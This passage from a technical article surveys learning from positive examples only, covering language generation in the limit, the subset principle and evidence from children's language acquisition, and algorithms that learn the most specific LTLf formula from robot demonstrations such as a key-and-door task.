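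The learner could also return the last formula in the chain instead of a trace. *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026) calls generators that output a language in this way "index-based". From some point on, each formula returned would be either equivalent to the task formula or more specific. A robot rewarded for satisfying such a formula would never be rewarded for touching lava or for reaching the door before the key. But the designer would have no way to know when that point had been reached.

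For a finite list of infinite languages, Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that generation needs only a fixed number of different examples, which depends on the list but not on the target. No fixed number is enough for identification, as the example of "true" and G ¬l shows. With those two candidates, a generator can produce lava-free traces, which are valid either way. More generally, it can produce strings that belong to every consistent language. Some groups of languages may have only finitely many strings in common, but once the generator has seen more different examples than the largest of these finite overlaps contains, the consistent languages must share infinitely many strings. A size bound therefore guarantees that a fixed number of examples is enough for generation, but not for identification, provided that the candidates all have infinite languages.

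### The cost in coverage

A generator can succeed while producing only a small part of the target. In the key-and-door task, it could have the robot fetch the key at the first step, wait longer in empty cells in each new trace, and then go to the door. Every trace would be new and valid, but the generator would never produce a run in which the robot looks around before finding the key. Kleinberg and Mullainathan note that their algorithm may draw its strings from thinner and thinner parts of the target.

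*Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025) measures this coverage by listing the target's strings in a fixed order and finding what fraction of the first N the generator ever produces. The lower density is roughly the level that this fraction stays above as N grows. It can be zero for the original algorithm, but another algorithm guarantees a fixed positive density for every target. The first guarantee was 1/8, and *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) raised it to 1/2, the best possible. Even a generator given the target could not guarantee more, because the teacher can show one new string for each one the generator produces, and strings already shown do not count.

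Output with a density of 1/2 can still have large gaps. According to *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026), for some collections no generator can avoid long stretches of the order where it produces almost nothing. *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (2026) relaxes the validity side of the trade-off by letting the generator keep making mistakes forever. It measures both how many of the generator's strings are valid and how much of the target they cover.

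How much the lost coverage matters depends on what the formula is for. A robot that has to fetch a key and open a door needs only one good way to do it, so a formula that is too narrow may still be useful for planning or as a reward. But a monitor has to judge every trace it receives, so a formula that is too narrow will make it raise false alarms about successful runs. A guarantee about generation doesn't prevent this. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) studies the monitor's problem in the same setting, with a learner that has to recognise invalid strings instead of producing valid ones.

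## What is the subset principle, and how well does it describe children's learning?

Children learning their first language are in much the same position as Gold's learner. They hear sentences, but people rarely tell them which strings of words are not sentences. According to Lust, studies of first-language learning have found little or no significant negative evidence of this kind. Yet children learn grammars that exclude many strings of words.

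Robert Berwick (1985), in *The Acquisition of Syntactic Knowledge*, proposed the subset principle, which says that children manage this by always guessing the narrowest language that fits the sentences they have heard so far. Rita Manzini and Kenneth Wexler (1987), in *Parameters, Binding Theory, and Learnability*, stated it for a theory of grammar in which children are born with Universal Grammar, knowledge that limits what a human language can be. Universal Grammar leaves open a fixed set of choices, called parameters, and the child must find the setting of each one. One parameter, for example, determines whether question words move to the front of the sentence, as in English, or stay in place, as in Japanese. In Manzini and Wexler's version, the learner sets a parameter to the value that gives the smallest language compatible with the sentences heard.

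### One parameter with nested settings

Manzini and Wexler's main example is how far a reflexive word such as "himself" can be from the mention of the person it refers to. In English, the two must be close, roughly in the same clause. The Japanese reflexive "zibun" can refer to someone mentioned much further away in the sentence. The table applies the English and Japanese settings to three English sentences that Lust discusses.

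| Sentence | Who "himself" can be, local setting | Who "himself" can be, long-distance setting |
|---|---|---|
| John admires himself | John | John |
| John wants Tom to admire himself | Tom | Tom or John |
| John wants Tom to make Sam adore himself | Sam | Sam, Tom or John |

The two settings allow the same strings of words, so the languages have to be sets of sentences paired with meanings. The local setting allows three of these pairs. The long-distance setting allows the same three and three more, so the local language is a proper subset of the long-distance one. (Manzini and Wexler's full parameter has five settings, and for reflexives each one's language contains the one before.)

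For ordinary pronouns, the order is reversed, so the local setting gives the larger language. "Himself" must refer to someone named within a certain distance, whereas "him" must not. With the local setting, "him" can refer to John in the second sentence, and to John or Tom in the third. With the long-distance setting, it can refer only to somebody outside the sentence. Manzini and Wexler conclude that a child sets the parameter separately for each word, starting with the local setting for "himself" and the long-distance setting for "him".

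### Why guess small?

Suppose a child learning Japanese starts with the local setting. Eventually the child will hear "zibun" used for a person further away in the sentence, in a situation that makes clear who is meant, and can then move to the larger language. But a child learning English who starts with the long-distance setting will never hear a sentence that contradicts it, because every English sentence, with its correct meaning, also belongs to the long-distance language.

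Pearl, in *How statistical learning can play well with Universal Grammar*, explains that two kinds of learner that linguists had proposed fail because of this. One waits for a sentence that only the correct setting allows, but no such sentence exists when the correct language is the smaller one. The other waits for a sentence that its current setting forbids, so it never corrects a setting that is too permissive.

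Learning by gradual reward doesn't help either. Pearl describes a scheme in which a child picks a setting at random according to its current probability, then raises that probability if the setting fits the next sentence and lowers it if not. If the correct language is the smaller of two, both settings fit every sentence, so the child always rewards whichever one it picked. Let p be the probability of the correct setting and r the learning rate. The child picks the correct setting with probability p, which raises p by r(1 − p), and picks the other with probability 1 − p, which lowers p by rp. The average change is p × r(1 − p) − (1 − p) × rp = 0. The probability drifts at random until the child almost always picks the same setting, and a child who starts at 50:50 ends up with the overgeneral language half the time.

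Starting with the smaller language works only if the child keeps that guess until a sentence contradicts it. A child who changed settings without such evidence could move from the local setting to the long-distance one, and no English sentence would give the child a reason to switch back.

### How well does it fit what children do?

Berwick, quoted by Lust, claimed that the principle covers every constraint on the order of acquisition that linguists had proposed. But many parameters do not have nested settings. In English the verb comes before its object ("see the penguin"), and in Japanese it comes after ("the penguin see"). Neither language contains the other, so a child who guesses wrong soon hears sentences that contradict the guess, and the principle does not determine which setting to try first.

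Even when one setting of a parameter normally produces a subset of the language that another setting produces, the other parameters can change that relation. Allowing an object to move to the front of the sentence ("peas I like") normally makes a language larger, but it adds nothing to a language whose words can already come in any order. Manzini and Wexler had to assume that such interactions do not change the subset relations, so that a child can set each parameter independently.

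Lust tested the principle against studies of young children and found that some predictions failed. Berwick reasoned that pronouns can occur in more structures than reflexives, so a child who meets an unfamiliar pronoun or reflexive should first treat it as a reflexive. He added that the principle did not strictly require this, because the two hardly overlap. In the studies Lust reviews, children sometimes treat pronouns like reflexives and sometimes treat reflexives like pronouns, depending on the context.

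Another prediction was that children would first treat a link between two parts of a sentence as obligatory, since an optional link allows more meanings. Lust and colleagues tested this with sentences that have an unspoken subject, which adult grammar ties to the subject of the main clause. When the children repeated these sentences, they often put in a pronoun and a tensed verb, and they treated the link as optional.

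Lust's explanation is that people had applied the principle by comparing the sizes of languages, when they should have compared how restrictive the grammars are. The two comparisons can give opposite predictions. Sentences with a bare verb ("he ate") form a subset of sentences with or without an object ("he ate", "he ate a meal"), so a child who compares languages should begin with bare verbs. But in some theories, a bare verb is a verb phrase with a part deleted, and a grammar without deletion rules is more restrictive, so a child who compares grammars should begin with full phrases. Lust finds that comparing grammars fits the data better. It also makes the principle harder to test, because the predictions depend on which theory of grammar is right.

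The reflexive parameter itself is disputed. *Language acquisition and the Subset Principle* argues instead that pronouns do not vary between languages and that reflexives fall into three types. It concludes that nobody has yet substantiated the assumption behind the principle.

Older learners don't seem to follow the subset principle reliably either. Thomas gave 96 people learning English as a second language a 30-item questionnaire about who a reflexive refers to. Unlike native speakers, they let it refer to somebody outside its own clause. Thomas found little sign that they were applying the rules of their first language. They had apparently chosen a setting that allows too many interpretations, with no sentence to justify it. Since they were not children learning a first language, the result is stronger evidence against the principle as a general rule of language learning than against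 it as a description of infants.

### What a forgetful learner has to give up

The subset principle also conflicts with a common assumption about how children learn, as Janet Dean Fodor and William Sakas (2005) argue in *The Subset Principle in Syntax*. Many models assume that a child adjusts the grammar after each sentence and then forgets the sentence, keeping only the current grammar. Their argument goes like this:

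1. The principle requires the smallest language that fits the available sentences.
2. A learner with no memory of past sentences has only the current one available.
3. When that sentence contradicts the current grammar, the learner must therefore move to the smallest language that contains this one sentence.
4. A single sentence shows only a few of a language's constructions, so the new grammar leaves out others that the learner had correctly acquired before.

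Suppose a child has learned from "peas I like" that objects can move to the front. The child then hears "who did you talk to?", which leaves a preposition stranded at the end. The smallest language with stranded prepositions does not have fronted objects, so the child gives up fronting, which Fodor and Sakas call retrenchment. When the child next hears a fronted object, they regain fronting but lose stranding. A sentence such as "that chair I sat on" would establish both, but no sentence shows every construction in English, so with enough parameters the child may never have all of them right at once.

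Extending the old language just enough to include the new sentence can leave the child with a language that is too large, because the old guess may have been wrong. A child could take "peas I like" as evidence that objects always come first. On hearing "I like peas", this child would add the new order and keep the old one, and might settle on a language that allows almost any order. No English sentence would contradict that language. A child who doesn't remember the earlier sentences can't tell which parts of the grammar they supported and which were mistakes.

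One remedy is for the learner to remember the sentences it hears. It can then look for the smallest language that contains all of them, and it loses nothing it has correctly learned. But the store grows with every sentence, and the learner has to check each new grammar against all of it. That would be hard for a small child, and even adults soon forget the exact wording of what they hear.

The learner could instead remember which grammars have failed. It starts with a list of grammars, ordered so that each language comes before the larger languages that contain it, and crosses out each grammar that a sentence contradicts. The learner then doesn't need to remember sentences, and it can't return to a grammar that is too small. However, the child would need to be born with the list or with some compact way of generating it. As Pearl notes, n two-valued parameters give 2ⁿ grammars, which for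 30 parameters is more than a billion. The learner may also have to work through many small languages before it reaches the right one, and a single slip of the tongue by a parent could permanently eliminate the correct grammar. Fodor, Sakas and Hoskey (2007) later developed models of this kind, with the grammars arranged in a lattice that records which languages contain which.

A less demanding option is to give each parameter a default, the setting with the smaller language, and to make every change permanent. A child who has learned about fronting then keeps that setting. But this works only if the parameters don't interact, and it makes wrong changes permanent too. To avoid wrong changes, the learner has to ignore every sentence it could explain in more than one way. Checking for other explanations adds work for each sentence, and some parameters may have no unambiguous sentences to set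 them.

### How children recover from "goed"

Children overgeneralize. English-speaking children, for example, commonly say "goed" for "went", sometimes after they have already used "went" correctly. A child whose grammar allows both forms has a language that is too large, and no correct sentence shows that "goed" is wrong. By the reasoning behind the subset principle, this child should be unable to learn to reject "goed", but children do learn to reject it.

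Yang (2016), in *The Price of Linguistic Productivity*, explains why children start saying "goed". On his account, a child adopts a rule when using it is faster on average than remembering every word separately. A rule that could apply to N words meets this condition if it has no more than N / ln N exceptions, where ln is the natural logarithm. A child who knows 100 verbs can tolerate 21 irregular ones, and a child who knows 1,000 can tolerate 144. The most common English verbs are often irregular, so a small vocabulary may contain too many exceptions for "add -ed" to be worthwhile. Once the child has learned enough regular verbs, they adopt the rule and apply it to irregular verbs too, which produces "goed". Pearl finds the idea promising but says there is still little evidence that children learn this way. The main support comes from an experiment in which children aged five to eight learned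 an artificial language.

In *A Multiple Process Solution to the Logical Problem of Language Acquisition*, Brian MacWhinney (2004) attributes children's recovery from errors like "goed" partly to competition between two forms with the same meaning. "Goed" is supported by analogy with regular verbs such as "jumped" and "played", while "went" is supported by memory, which strengthens a little each time the child hears it. While the memory is weak, the regular pattern sometimes wins. Eventually the child retrieves "went" quickly and reliably, and "goed" disappears without anyone correcting it. MacWhinney combines competition with several other processes, including caution, since young children tend to use a new word only in the kinds of phrases where they have heard it.

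This works only if there is a competing expression and the child recognises that it means the same thing. That is easy enough with "went". It might even work for the reflexives, because an English speaker who means that John wants Tom to admire John says "him", not "himself".

A defender of the subset principle can reply that it was meant for the parameters of syntax, not the endings of individual verbs. This is fair about "goed", but the defender then concedes that children have some way to retreat from a language that is too large, which makes the original argument that they must never enter one much weaker.

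### Can a missing sentence count as evidence?

If a child's grammar allows some kind of sentence but nobody ever says one, the child could take this as a hint that the language doesn't allow it. Linguists call this indirect negative evidence. Pearl shows how it follows from Bayesian inference, which weighs hypotheses by how probable they make the data. Suppose the correct language has ten sentences, a rival has the same ten and ten more, and all the sentences in each language are equally likely. A shared sentence then has probability 1/10 under the smaller language and 1/20 under the larger, so a child with no initial preference who hears one will favour the smaller language 2 to 1. After five such sentences, the ratio is 32 to 1.

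This gives the same preference as the subset principle, but the preference has a definite strength, which grows with the evidence. This kind of inference is also not specific to language. Pearl cites experiments which suggest that infants and young children can reason this way, and she argues that linguists therefore need not assume that the subset principle is inborn. The child would still need a set of candidate grammars, because reasoning this way only selects among hypotheses the child already has.

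The strength of the preference depends heavily on how often the missing sentences would occur if the larger language were the right one. In Pearl's example, the larger language would produce one of its extra sentences half the time, so their absence is strong evidence for the smaller language. If the extra sentences made up only 1% of speech, each shared sentence would favour the smaller language by just 1 to 0.99, and the child would need to hear 345 of them to reach 32 to 1.

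Yang argues that real cases are worse than this. English speakers say "the cat is asleep" but not "the asleep cat", and the same goes for "afraid", "alone" and "awake". Jeremy Boyd and Adele Goldberg (2011), in *Learning What Not to Say*, explain this by competition, much as MacWhinney explains "went". People who could have said "the asleep cat" say "the cat that's asleep" instead, and the listener concludes that the shorter phrase is not allowed. In their experiments, adults who heard a similar invented adjective in a clause like "that's asleep" became less willing to put it before a noun. This did not happen when there was another reason to use the clause, such as a second, longer description that could not go before the noun.

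However, these adults heard the relevant clauses from an experimenter, and Yang's objection is about what children hear. Clauses like "the cat that's asleep" are rare in speech to children, and many ordinary adjectives never appear before a noun in that speech, even though they could. A child who treated every such gap as a prohibition would rule out acceptable phrases along with "the asleep cat". If the child required more evidence, they would fail to rule out "the asleep cat".

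Yang's alternative uses only sentences that children do hear. "Asleep" behaves like "over" or "out". The baby can fall right asleep, just as the cup can fall right over, but most speakers wouldn't call the baby "right tired". Nobody says "the over cup" either, so a child who notices the resemblance can group "asleep" with these words and avoid "the asleep cat", provided enough similar adjectives behave this way to meet the threshold for a rule. A Bayesian learner whose hypotheses concerned whole groups of words could also use this resemblance, but much of its success would then come from the groups and less from the missing phrases.

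### A learner that stores its demonstrations

A program that keeps every demonstration avoids retrenchment. A learner that forgets earlier demonstrations and can use any LTLf formula would conclude after "e k e d" that only this run is allowed, then after "k e d e" that only that run is. A program with all three key-and-door demonstrations can quickly test each candidate formula on all of them. It also needs no built-in list of which languages contain which, because it can compare the formulas itself, although this can be slow.

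Storing the demonstrations doesn't protect the learner from mistakes in them. If somebody demonstrates "k l d e" by accident, every formula that forbids lava becomes inconsistent with the data, and later correct demonstrations can't change that. The program could set the faulty trace aside and try again, which a child who had forgotten the faulty example could not do, but the subset principle gives it no reason to.

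Yang's objection applies almost unchanged to learning specifications from demonstrations. The three demonstrations never include lava or two steps in a row at the key. The task forbids only the lava, but a learner that prefers smaller languages will favour forbidding both. The learner also usually has no rival expression to help it, as "went" helps a child reject "goed". The nearest equivalent is a demonstrator who takes a longer route when a shorter one leads through lava. The detour suggests that lava is forbidden, provided that the learner knows the map and can assume that the demonstrator prefers to take fewer steps.

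Formulas, like parameters, are also not neatly nested, so more than one most specific formula can fit the same demonstrations, and the subset principle does not determine which to prefer.

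## When is there a single most specific formula?

Whether the demonstrations determine a single most specific formula depends on which formulas the learner can return. In *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*, Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) define the closure of the demonstrations as the set of traces allowed by every formula in the learner's class that fits the demonstrations. If some formula in the class allows exactly the traces in the closure, it implies every other formula that fits, so it is the only most specific formula, up to logical equivalence. If the class is finite and no formula in it allows exactly those traces, there are at least two most specific formulas, none of which implies another.

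### Any LTLf formula

In unrestricted LTLf, there is always exactly one most specific consistent formula, and it is the memorising formula. After the single demonstration "e k e d", it is:

e ∧ X(k ∧ X(e ∧ X d))

Because every trace here has four steps, the formula doesn't need the end marker ¬X true. For several demonstrations, the learner writes one such description for each and joins them with ∨:

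(e ∧ X(k ∧ X(e ∧ X d))) ∨ (k ∧ X(e ∧ X(d ∧ X e))) ∨ (e ∧ X(k ∧ X(d ∧ X e)))

The memorising formula allows only the three demonstrations. Every consistent formula has to allow them, so the memorising formula implies every other consistent formula. It also rejects the other 22 traces that complete the task.

The formula for "e k e d" has size nine, one less than the task formula. A size bound large enough for the task formula therefore also lets the learner memorise a single demonstration. The formula for all three demonstrations has size 20.

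Memorising several demonstrations this way depends on ∨. In *Extremal Separation Problems for Temporal Instance Queries* (2024), Jung, Ryzhikov and colleagues study temporal formulas as database queries that should match some recorded sequences and not others. They exclude ∨ from their query languages because it would often make the problem trivial.

### Conjunctions from a fixed list

Suppose instead that a designer writes a list of candidate clauses, and the learner can return any conjunction of them. Joining two such conjunctions with ∧ gives another conjunction of clauses from the list, so the class is closed under conjunction. If both fit the demonstrations, the new one does too. The learner could therefore join all the conjunctions that fit, and the result would be the single most specific formula.

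The learner can get the same result without going through the conjunctions one by one, by starting with every clause on the list and deleting each one that a demonstration violates. *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) uses this method for Boolean formulas, which have no temporal operators. Each clause there joins at most k variables or negated variables with "or". With t variables there are fewer than (2t)ᵏ⁺¹ such clauses, so for a small fixed k the learner can list them all.

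For the key-and-door task, suppose the list contains the task's three clauses and seven others.

| Clause | Meaning | First demonstration that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| F d | reach the door | none |
| F k | reach the key | none |
| F l | touch lava | e k e d |
| G ¬l | never touch lava | none |
| ¬d U k | reach the key before the door | none |
| ¬k U d | reach the door before the key | e k e d |
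| e | start in an empty cell | k e d e |
| G F d | end at the door | k e d e |
| G(k → X e) | always go straight from the key to an empty cell | e k d e |
| G ¬(k ∧ X k) | never spend two steps in a row at the key | none |

At first the conjunction allows no traces, because F l contradicts G ¬l. After "e k e d" it allows only that trace, after "k e d e" it allows four, and after "e k d e" it allows 18. Five clauses are left, and one of them, F k, is redundant because ¬d U k already requires the robot to reach the key. The result is the task formula plus the mistaken rule about staying at the key, which excludes 7 of the 25 successful traces. The demonstration "k k d e" would remove that rule and leave only the task formula.

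No successful demonstration violates a clause of the task, so the learner never deletes any of the task's clauses. The learned formula implies the task formula at every stage, and so allows no trace that violates the task. Valiant proves the same for his Boolean formulas: the learned formula is never true where the target formula is false, though it may be false where the target is true.

This guarantee holds only if the list contains all the task's clauses. If the designer forgets G ¬l, the remaining clauses allow "k l d e", and no successful demonstration can correct this.

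A very detailed list causes the opposite problem. Suppose it has one clause for each of the 256 traces, forbidding only that trace. The three demonstrations eliminate three clauses, and the other 253 together are equivalent to the memorising formula. There is still a single most specific formula, but it doesn't generalise beyond the demonstrations.

### How many demonstrations does elimination need?

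Suppose the demonstrations are independent random draws from a fixed source of successful traces, and the task is a conjunction of some of the n clauses on the list. The learned formula can then be wrong only by rejecting successful traces. We call a conjunction bad if it rejects more than a fraction ε of the traces from the source.

A random demonstration satisfies a particular bad conjunction with probability less than 1 − ε. All m demonstrations satisfy it with probability less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). The list gives 2ⁿ conjunctions, so the probability that any bad one fits all the demonstrations is at most 2ⁿ × e^(−εm). To keep this at or below δ, it is enough that:

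m ≥ (1/ε)(n ln 2 + ln(1/δ))

The dinner-table task of Shah and colleagues gives a realistic value for n. People set out up to eight pieces, such as plates and cutlery, while keeping their hands away from a centrepiece. One candidate clause covers the centrepiece, eight require a particular piece to be placed, and 8 × 7 = 56 require one piece to be placed before another, so n = 65. With ε = δ = 0.05, the bound is 20 × (65 × 0.693 + 2.996), or about 960 demonstrations. With that many, the learner has at least a 95% chance of finding a formula that accepts at least 95% of new successful traces.

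This worst-case guarantee holds for any source of successful traces. The calculation treats all 2ⁿ conjunctions as if they were bad and distinct. In practice, many clauses overlap, as F k and ¬d U k do, and a few varied demonstrations can delete most of the wrong clauses.

Valiant originally counted deletions instead. While the current formula is bad, each new demonstration deletes at least one clause with probability greater than ε, and there are at most n clauses to delete. His bound is 2h(n + ln h) when ε and δ both equal 1/h. For the dinner table this gives about 2,720 demonstrations, so the simpler calculation gives a tighter bound here.

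A sharper analysis replaces the number of clauses, n, with the VC dimension of the class, d, which is the largest number of traces that the conjunctions can accept and reject in every possible combination. It is never more than n, and it can be much smaller when clauses overlap. When the learner receives random, correctly labeled examples, the best possible number of examples is proportional to (1/ε)(d + ln(1/δ)), according to *PAC Learning with Improvements* (2025). Elimination achieves this even though it ignores the negative examples. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) proved this for every class that contains the intersection of any two of its languages, a question that earlier work had left open.

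Shah and colleagues had only 71 demonstrations. With δ still at 0.05, the bound guarantees only that the learned formula rejects no more than about 68% of successful traces. Their own learner, which weighs formulas by probability, did much better than this figure suggests. Using all 71 demonstrations, its best formula contained only one extra ordering, that the fork must come before the spoon. Four of the demonstrations violated this rule, so elimination would have deleted it at the first violation. But elimination would also have deleted a correct clause if one demonstrator had violated it by mistake.

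### Formulas under a size bound

Designers can't always list the clauses in advance. The size bound that Roy and colleagues use doesn't require such a list. If at least one consistent formula fits within the bound, there is at least one most specific formula within it.

A size bound usually breaks closure under conjunction. With a bound of three subformulas, the learner can return F d, which has two, or G ¬l, which has three. It can't return F d ∧ G ¬l, which has six: d, l, ¬l, F d, G ¬l and the whole formula.

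Under this bound, the three demonstrations leave eight most specific formulas. F d isn't one of them, because X F d ("be at the door at some step after the first") has size three and is more specific.

| Most specific formula | Meaning | Traces allowed | A trace it wrongly allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| G ¬l | never touch lava | 81 | e e e e |
| e U k | only empty cells before the key | 85 | k l l l |
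| k U e | only the key before an empty cell | 85 | e l l l |
| k ∨ X k | at the key at step 1 or 2 | 112 | k e e e |
| e ∨ X e | in an empty cell at step 1 or 2 | 112 | e l e d |
| X F d | at the door after step 1 | 148 | l e e d |
| X F e | in an empty cell after step 1 | 148 | l l l e |
| X ¬d | not at the door at step 2 | 192 | l l l l |

None of these formulas implies another, so the subset principle gives no reason to choose one over the rest. G ¬l allows the fewest traces, but the principle compares languages by inclusion, not by number of traces. Roy and colleagues accept any one of the most specific formulas and leave finding them all to future work.

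More demonstrations reduce the number of candidates but don't narrow them to one. All 25 successful traces satisfy G ¬l, X F d and e U k, so these three remain however many demonstrations the learner is given. Together they are equivalent to the task formula, because a robot that never touches lava and meets only empty cells before the key can't have reached the door first. The learner can find every part of the task within the bound, but it can return only one.

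Other restrictions on the form of a formula can have the same effect. Jung and colleagues consider queries that describe a single chain of events, such as "A, and later B". Suppose A comes before B in one recorded sequence and after it in another. "Eventually A" and "eventually B" both fit, but no single chain can require both events, because their order differs. If queries can also join chains with ∧, "eventually A and eventually B" becomes the single most specific query. For single chains, an algorithm can quickly check whether a query is one of the most specific, but checking whether it is the only one is coNP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

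### Why the choice matters

Suppose the task is simple enough for a bound of three, and every demonstration is one of the three traces in the example. A learner that returns G ¬l will wrongly accept "e e e e" if the task is "reach the door", and one that returns X F d will wrongly accept "l e e d" if the task is "never touch lava". The demonstrations are the same in both cases, so repeating them will not help the learner choose between the formulas. The conjunction of the two formulas rejects both bad traces, but it is too large for the bound.

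Ben-David and colleagues analyse the general case, where a learner sees only random positive examples and must return a hypothesis from its class, but its errors on negative examples also count. They prove that some infinite classes are learnable even though the closure is not always in the class. The learner chooses at random from a list of consistent hypotheses, built so that few of them accept any given trace outside the closure.

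This doesn't work for a finite class, such as the formulas within a size bound. Any learner choosing among N hypotheses must pick at least one of them with a probability of 1/N or more. If that hypothesis accepts a trace outside the closure, the risk of error on that trace can't fall below 1/N. Their theorem implies that a finite class is learnable in this sense only if it always contains the closure, which means that there is always a single most specific formula.

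With a size bound, a learner can still identify the correct formula in Gold's model, because the teacher eventually shows every successful trace. But random demonstrations may never include the traces that rule out the wrong formulas.

### Limiting each clause instead of the whole formula

One solution is to limit the size of each clause but not the number of clauses. The class is then closed under conjunction again, and elimination can use every formula up to the chosen size as a candidate clause.

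With a limit of three on each clause, the three demonstrations give a formula equivalent to the conjunction of all eight formulas in the table. It allows seven traces, all of which complete the task: the three demonstrations and "k e d k", "k e d d", "k e e d" and "k e k d". Adding two demonstrations, "k d k k" and "e e k d", eliminates the five unwanted formulas in the table, and the resulting formula allows exactly the 25 successful traces.

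Ehlers and colleagues use a type of automaton that splits into chains of states, where each chain describes one way a trace can go wrong. They limit the length of a chain and keep every chain up to that length that rejects none of the demonstrations. They prove that, for a given limit, all the most specific automata have the same language. They contrast this with a method by Avellaneda and Petrenko, which limits the total number of states and can give different languages for the same demonstrations.

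The disadvantage is that the result can be long, since nothing limits the number of clauses. When Ehlers and colleagues tested their method on rules for a hardware communication protocol, it recovered the right formula given enough examples. With too few, the automata became quite large, because the examples had not yet ruled out many accidental restrictions.

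## How do learners search for the most specific formula of limited size?

Even with a size bound, a learner has far too many formulas to compare every consistent pair. With four symbols and eight operators (¬, ∧, ∨, →, X, F, G and U), there are up to 3 × 10¹⁸ ways to build a formula from ten subformulas, and the key-and-door task formula has size ten. Practical learners therefore start with a very general guess and keep replacing it with a more specific one until no consistent replacement exists.

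Avellaneda and Petrenko posed this search problem for finite automata in *Inferring DFA without Negative Examples* (presented in 2018, published in 2019). The user supplies the demonstrations and a maximum number of states, n. The learner must find an automaton with at most n states that accepts every demonstration, such that no other automaton meeting both conditions has a language that is a strict subset of its language. In 2022, Roy and colleagues posed the same problem for LTLf, limiting formula size instead of the number of states. Several solutions may exist, but in both versions the learner needs to find only one.

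### Shrinking an automaton round by round

Both groups use a SAT solver, a program that either finds values that make a propositional formula true or proves that none exist. In Avellaneda and Petrenko's method, the solver looks for an automaton that accepts the demonstrations and rejects a growing list of negative examples, which the learner generates itself by comparing candidates. Roy and colleagues object that this learner wastes effort examining many automata that are no more specific than its current guess.

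Their own "symbolic" algorithm makes the comparison part of the solver's problem. It starts with the one-state automaton that accepts every trace. In each round, the solver looks for a new automaton that meets four constraints:

- It is a valid automaton, with exactly one next state for every state and symbol.
- It accepts every demonstration.
- It accepts nothing that the current automaton rejects. To enforce this, the encoding tracks every pair of states that the two automata can reach by reading the same trace. If the current automaton rejects in its half of the pair, the new one must reject in the other half.
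- It rejects at least one trace that the current automaton accepts. The solver has to produce such a trace, but it need not look beyond n² steps, because two automata of this size with different languages always differ on a trace that short.

The last two constraints together make the new language a proper subset of the old one. If the solver finds such an automaton, it becomes the current guess. If there is none, the current guess is a most specific automaton, and the algorithm returns it. The search ends because each round moves to a smaller language, and only finitely many languages have an automaton with at most n states.

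Suppose n is two and the learner has the three key-and-door demonstrations. The solver might first find the automaton for "never touch lava", which moves to a rejecting state when it reads l and stays there. Any more specific automaton must also reject every trace that touches lava, so it needs one of its two states for those traces. To accept the demonstrations, it must stay in the other state when it reads e, k or d, so it accepts exactly the lava-free traces, just as the first automaton does. The search ends because no two-state automaton consistent with the demonstrations is more specific.

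The solver could just as well have started with "reach the door" and then moved to an automaton in which a second visit to the door cancels the first. That automaton accepts all three demonstrations, since none of them visits the door twice, but it rejects the successful run "k d d e".

### Why formulas need negative examples

The third constraint is difficult for LTLf because it concerns every possible trace. With automata, n² pairs of states are enough to cover all traces. A formula has no such short list of states, and the smallest equivalent automaton can be doubly exponential in the formula's size. The fourth constraint is easier because a single trace satisfies it.

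Roy and colleagues therefore remove the third constraint from the solver's problem and check it afterwards. They call this algorithm "semi-symbolic". In each round, the solver looks for a formula within the size bound that satisfies these conditions:

- Every demonstration satisfies it.
- Every negative example generated so far violates it.
- At least one trace satisfies the current formula but violates the new one.

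The learner then translates both formulas into automata and tests whether the new formula implies the current one. If it does, it becomes the current formula. If not, the learner finds a trace that satisfies the new formula but violates the current one, and adds this trace to the negative examples so that the solver can't return the same formula again. (The paper's description of this step swaps the two formulas, but its proof needs the trace described here.)

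The table shows one possible run on the three demonstrations with a size bound of three, starting from "true".

| Round | Formula found | Traces allowed | Does it imply the current formula? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F d | 175 | yes | F d becomes the current formula |
| 2 | G ¬l | 81 | no | "e e e e" becomes a negative example |
| 3 | X F d | 148 | yes | X F d becomes the current formula |
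| 4 | k ∨ X k | 112 | no | "k e e e" becomes a negative example |
| 5 | none | – | – | the learner returns X F d |

Every negative example violates the current formula, so any more specific formula must reject it too. Adding the example therefore never rules out an improvement on the current formula, but it can rule out other good answers. In this run, "e e e e" eliminates G ¬l, which is also one of the most specific formulas within the bound. If the solver had found G ¬l in the first round, the learner would have returned it instead.

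These negative examples also differ from the ones a teacher would supply, because they may be good runs. If the current formula were k ∨ X k ("at the key at step 1 or 2") and the solver found G ¬l, the learner could add "e e k d" as a negative example, although this run completes the task. The negative label means only that the trace does not satisfy the current formula.

Roy and colleagues also describe a purely counterexample-guided algorithm for LTLf, which removes the comparison from the solver's problem altogether. The solver can then return a formula of any kind, so the learner has three cases to handle:

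- If the new formula is equivalent to the current one, the learner puts it on a list of formulas that the solver may not return again.
- If the new formula is more specific, it becomes the current one. The learner adds a trace that satisfies the old formula but not the new one, which eliminates the old formula.
- Otherwise, the learner adds a trace that satisfies the new formula but not the current one, which eliminates the new formula.

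Given enough time, both LTLf algorithms return a most specific formula within the bound.

### How the algorithms performed

In their 2022 experiments, Roy and colleagues first compared the symbolic algorithm for automata with Avellaneda and Petrenko's method. They generated 28 random automata with 2 to 10 states and drew 1,000 accepted traces of 1 to 10 steps from each. Both learners had 1,000 seconds per problem. On average, the symbolic algorithm needed 14% as many rounds but took 9% longer, so each round must have taken roughly eight times as long. Roy and colleagues say the symbolic algorithm requires less computation because it needs fewer rounds, but it saved no time on these problems.

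The LTLf test used 12 common patterns, including "p never happens", "p happens eventually" and combinations of such rules. For each pattern, the learners received 10,000 ten-step traces that satisfied it, a size bound of ten and a time limit of 1,000 seconds. The semi-symbolic algorithm ran 173.9% faster on average than the counterexample-guided one.

The semi-symbolic algorithm learned a formula at least as specific as the true one for five of the 12 patterns, and the counterexample-guided algorithm did so for three. These formulas allow no trace that violates the pattern, though they may reject some traces that satisfy it. For the other seven and nine patterns, respectively, the learned formula allows at least one trace that the true pattern forbids, which is the overgeneralization the method is meant to prevent. Roy and colleagues do not report the cause in each case.

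One possibility is that the learner found a most specific formula that isn't comparable with the true one, such as G ¬l for the task "reach the door". This would not break the guarantee, but it should be uncommon for simple patterns with a bound of ten. If a learned formula of size seven or less does not imply F d, the learner can add "∧ F d", which takes at most three more subformulas, and get a more specific formula within the bound. So only a formula of size eight or more could be most specific without implying F d.

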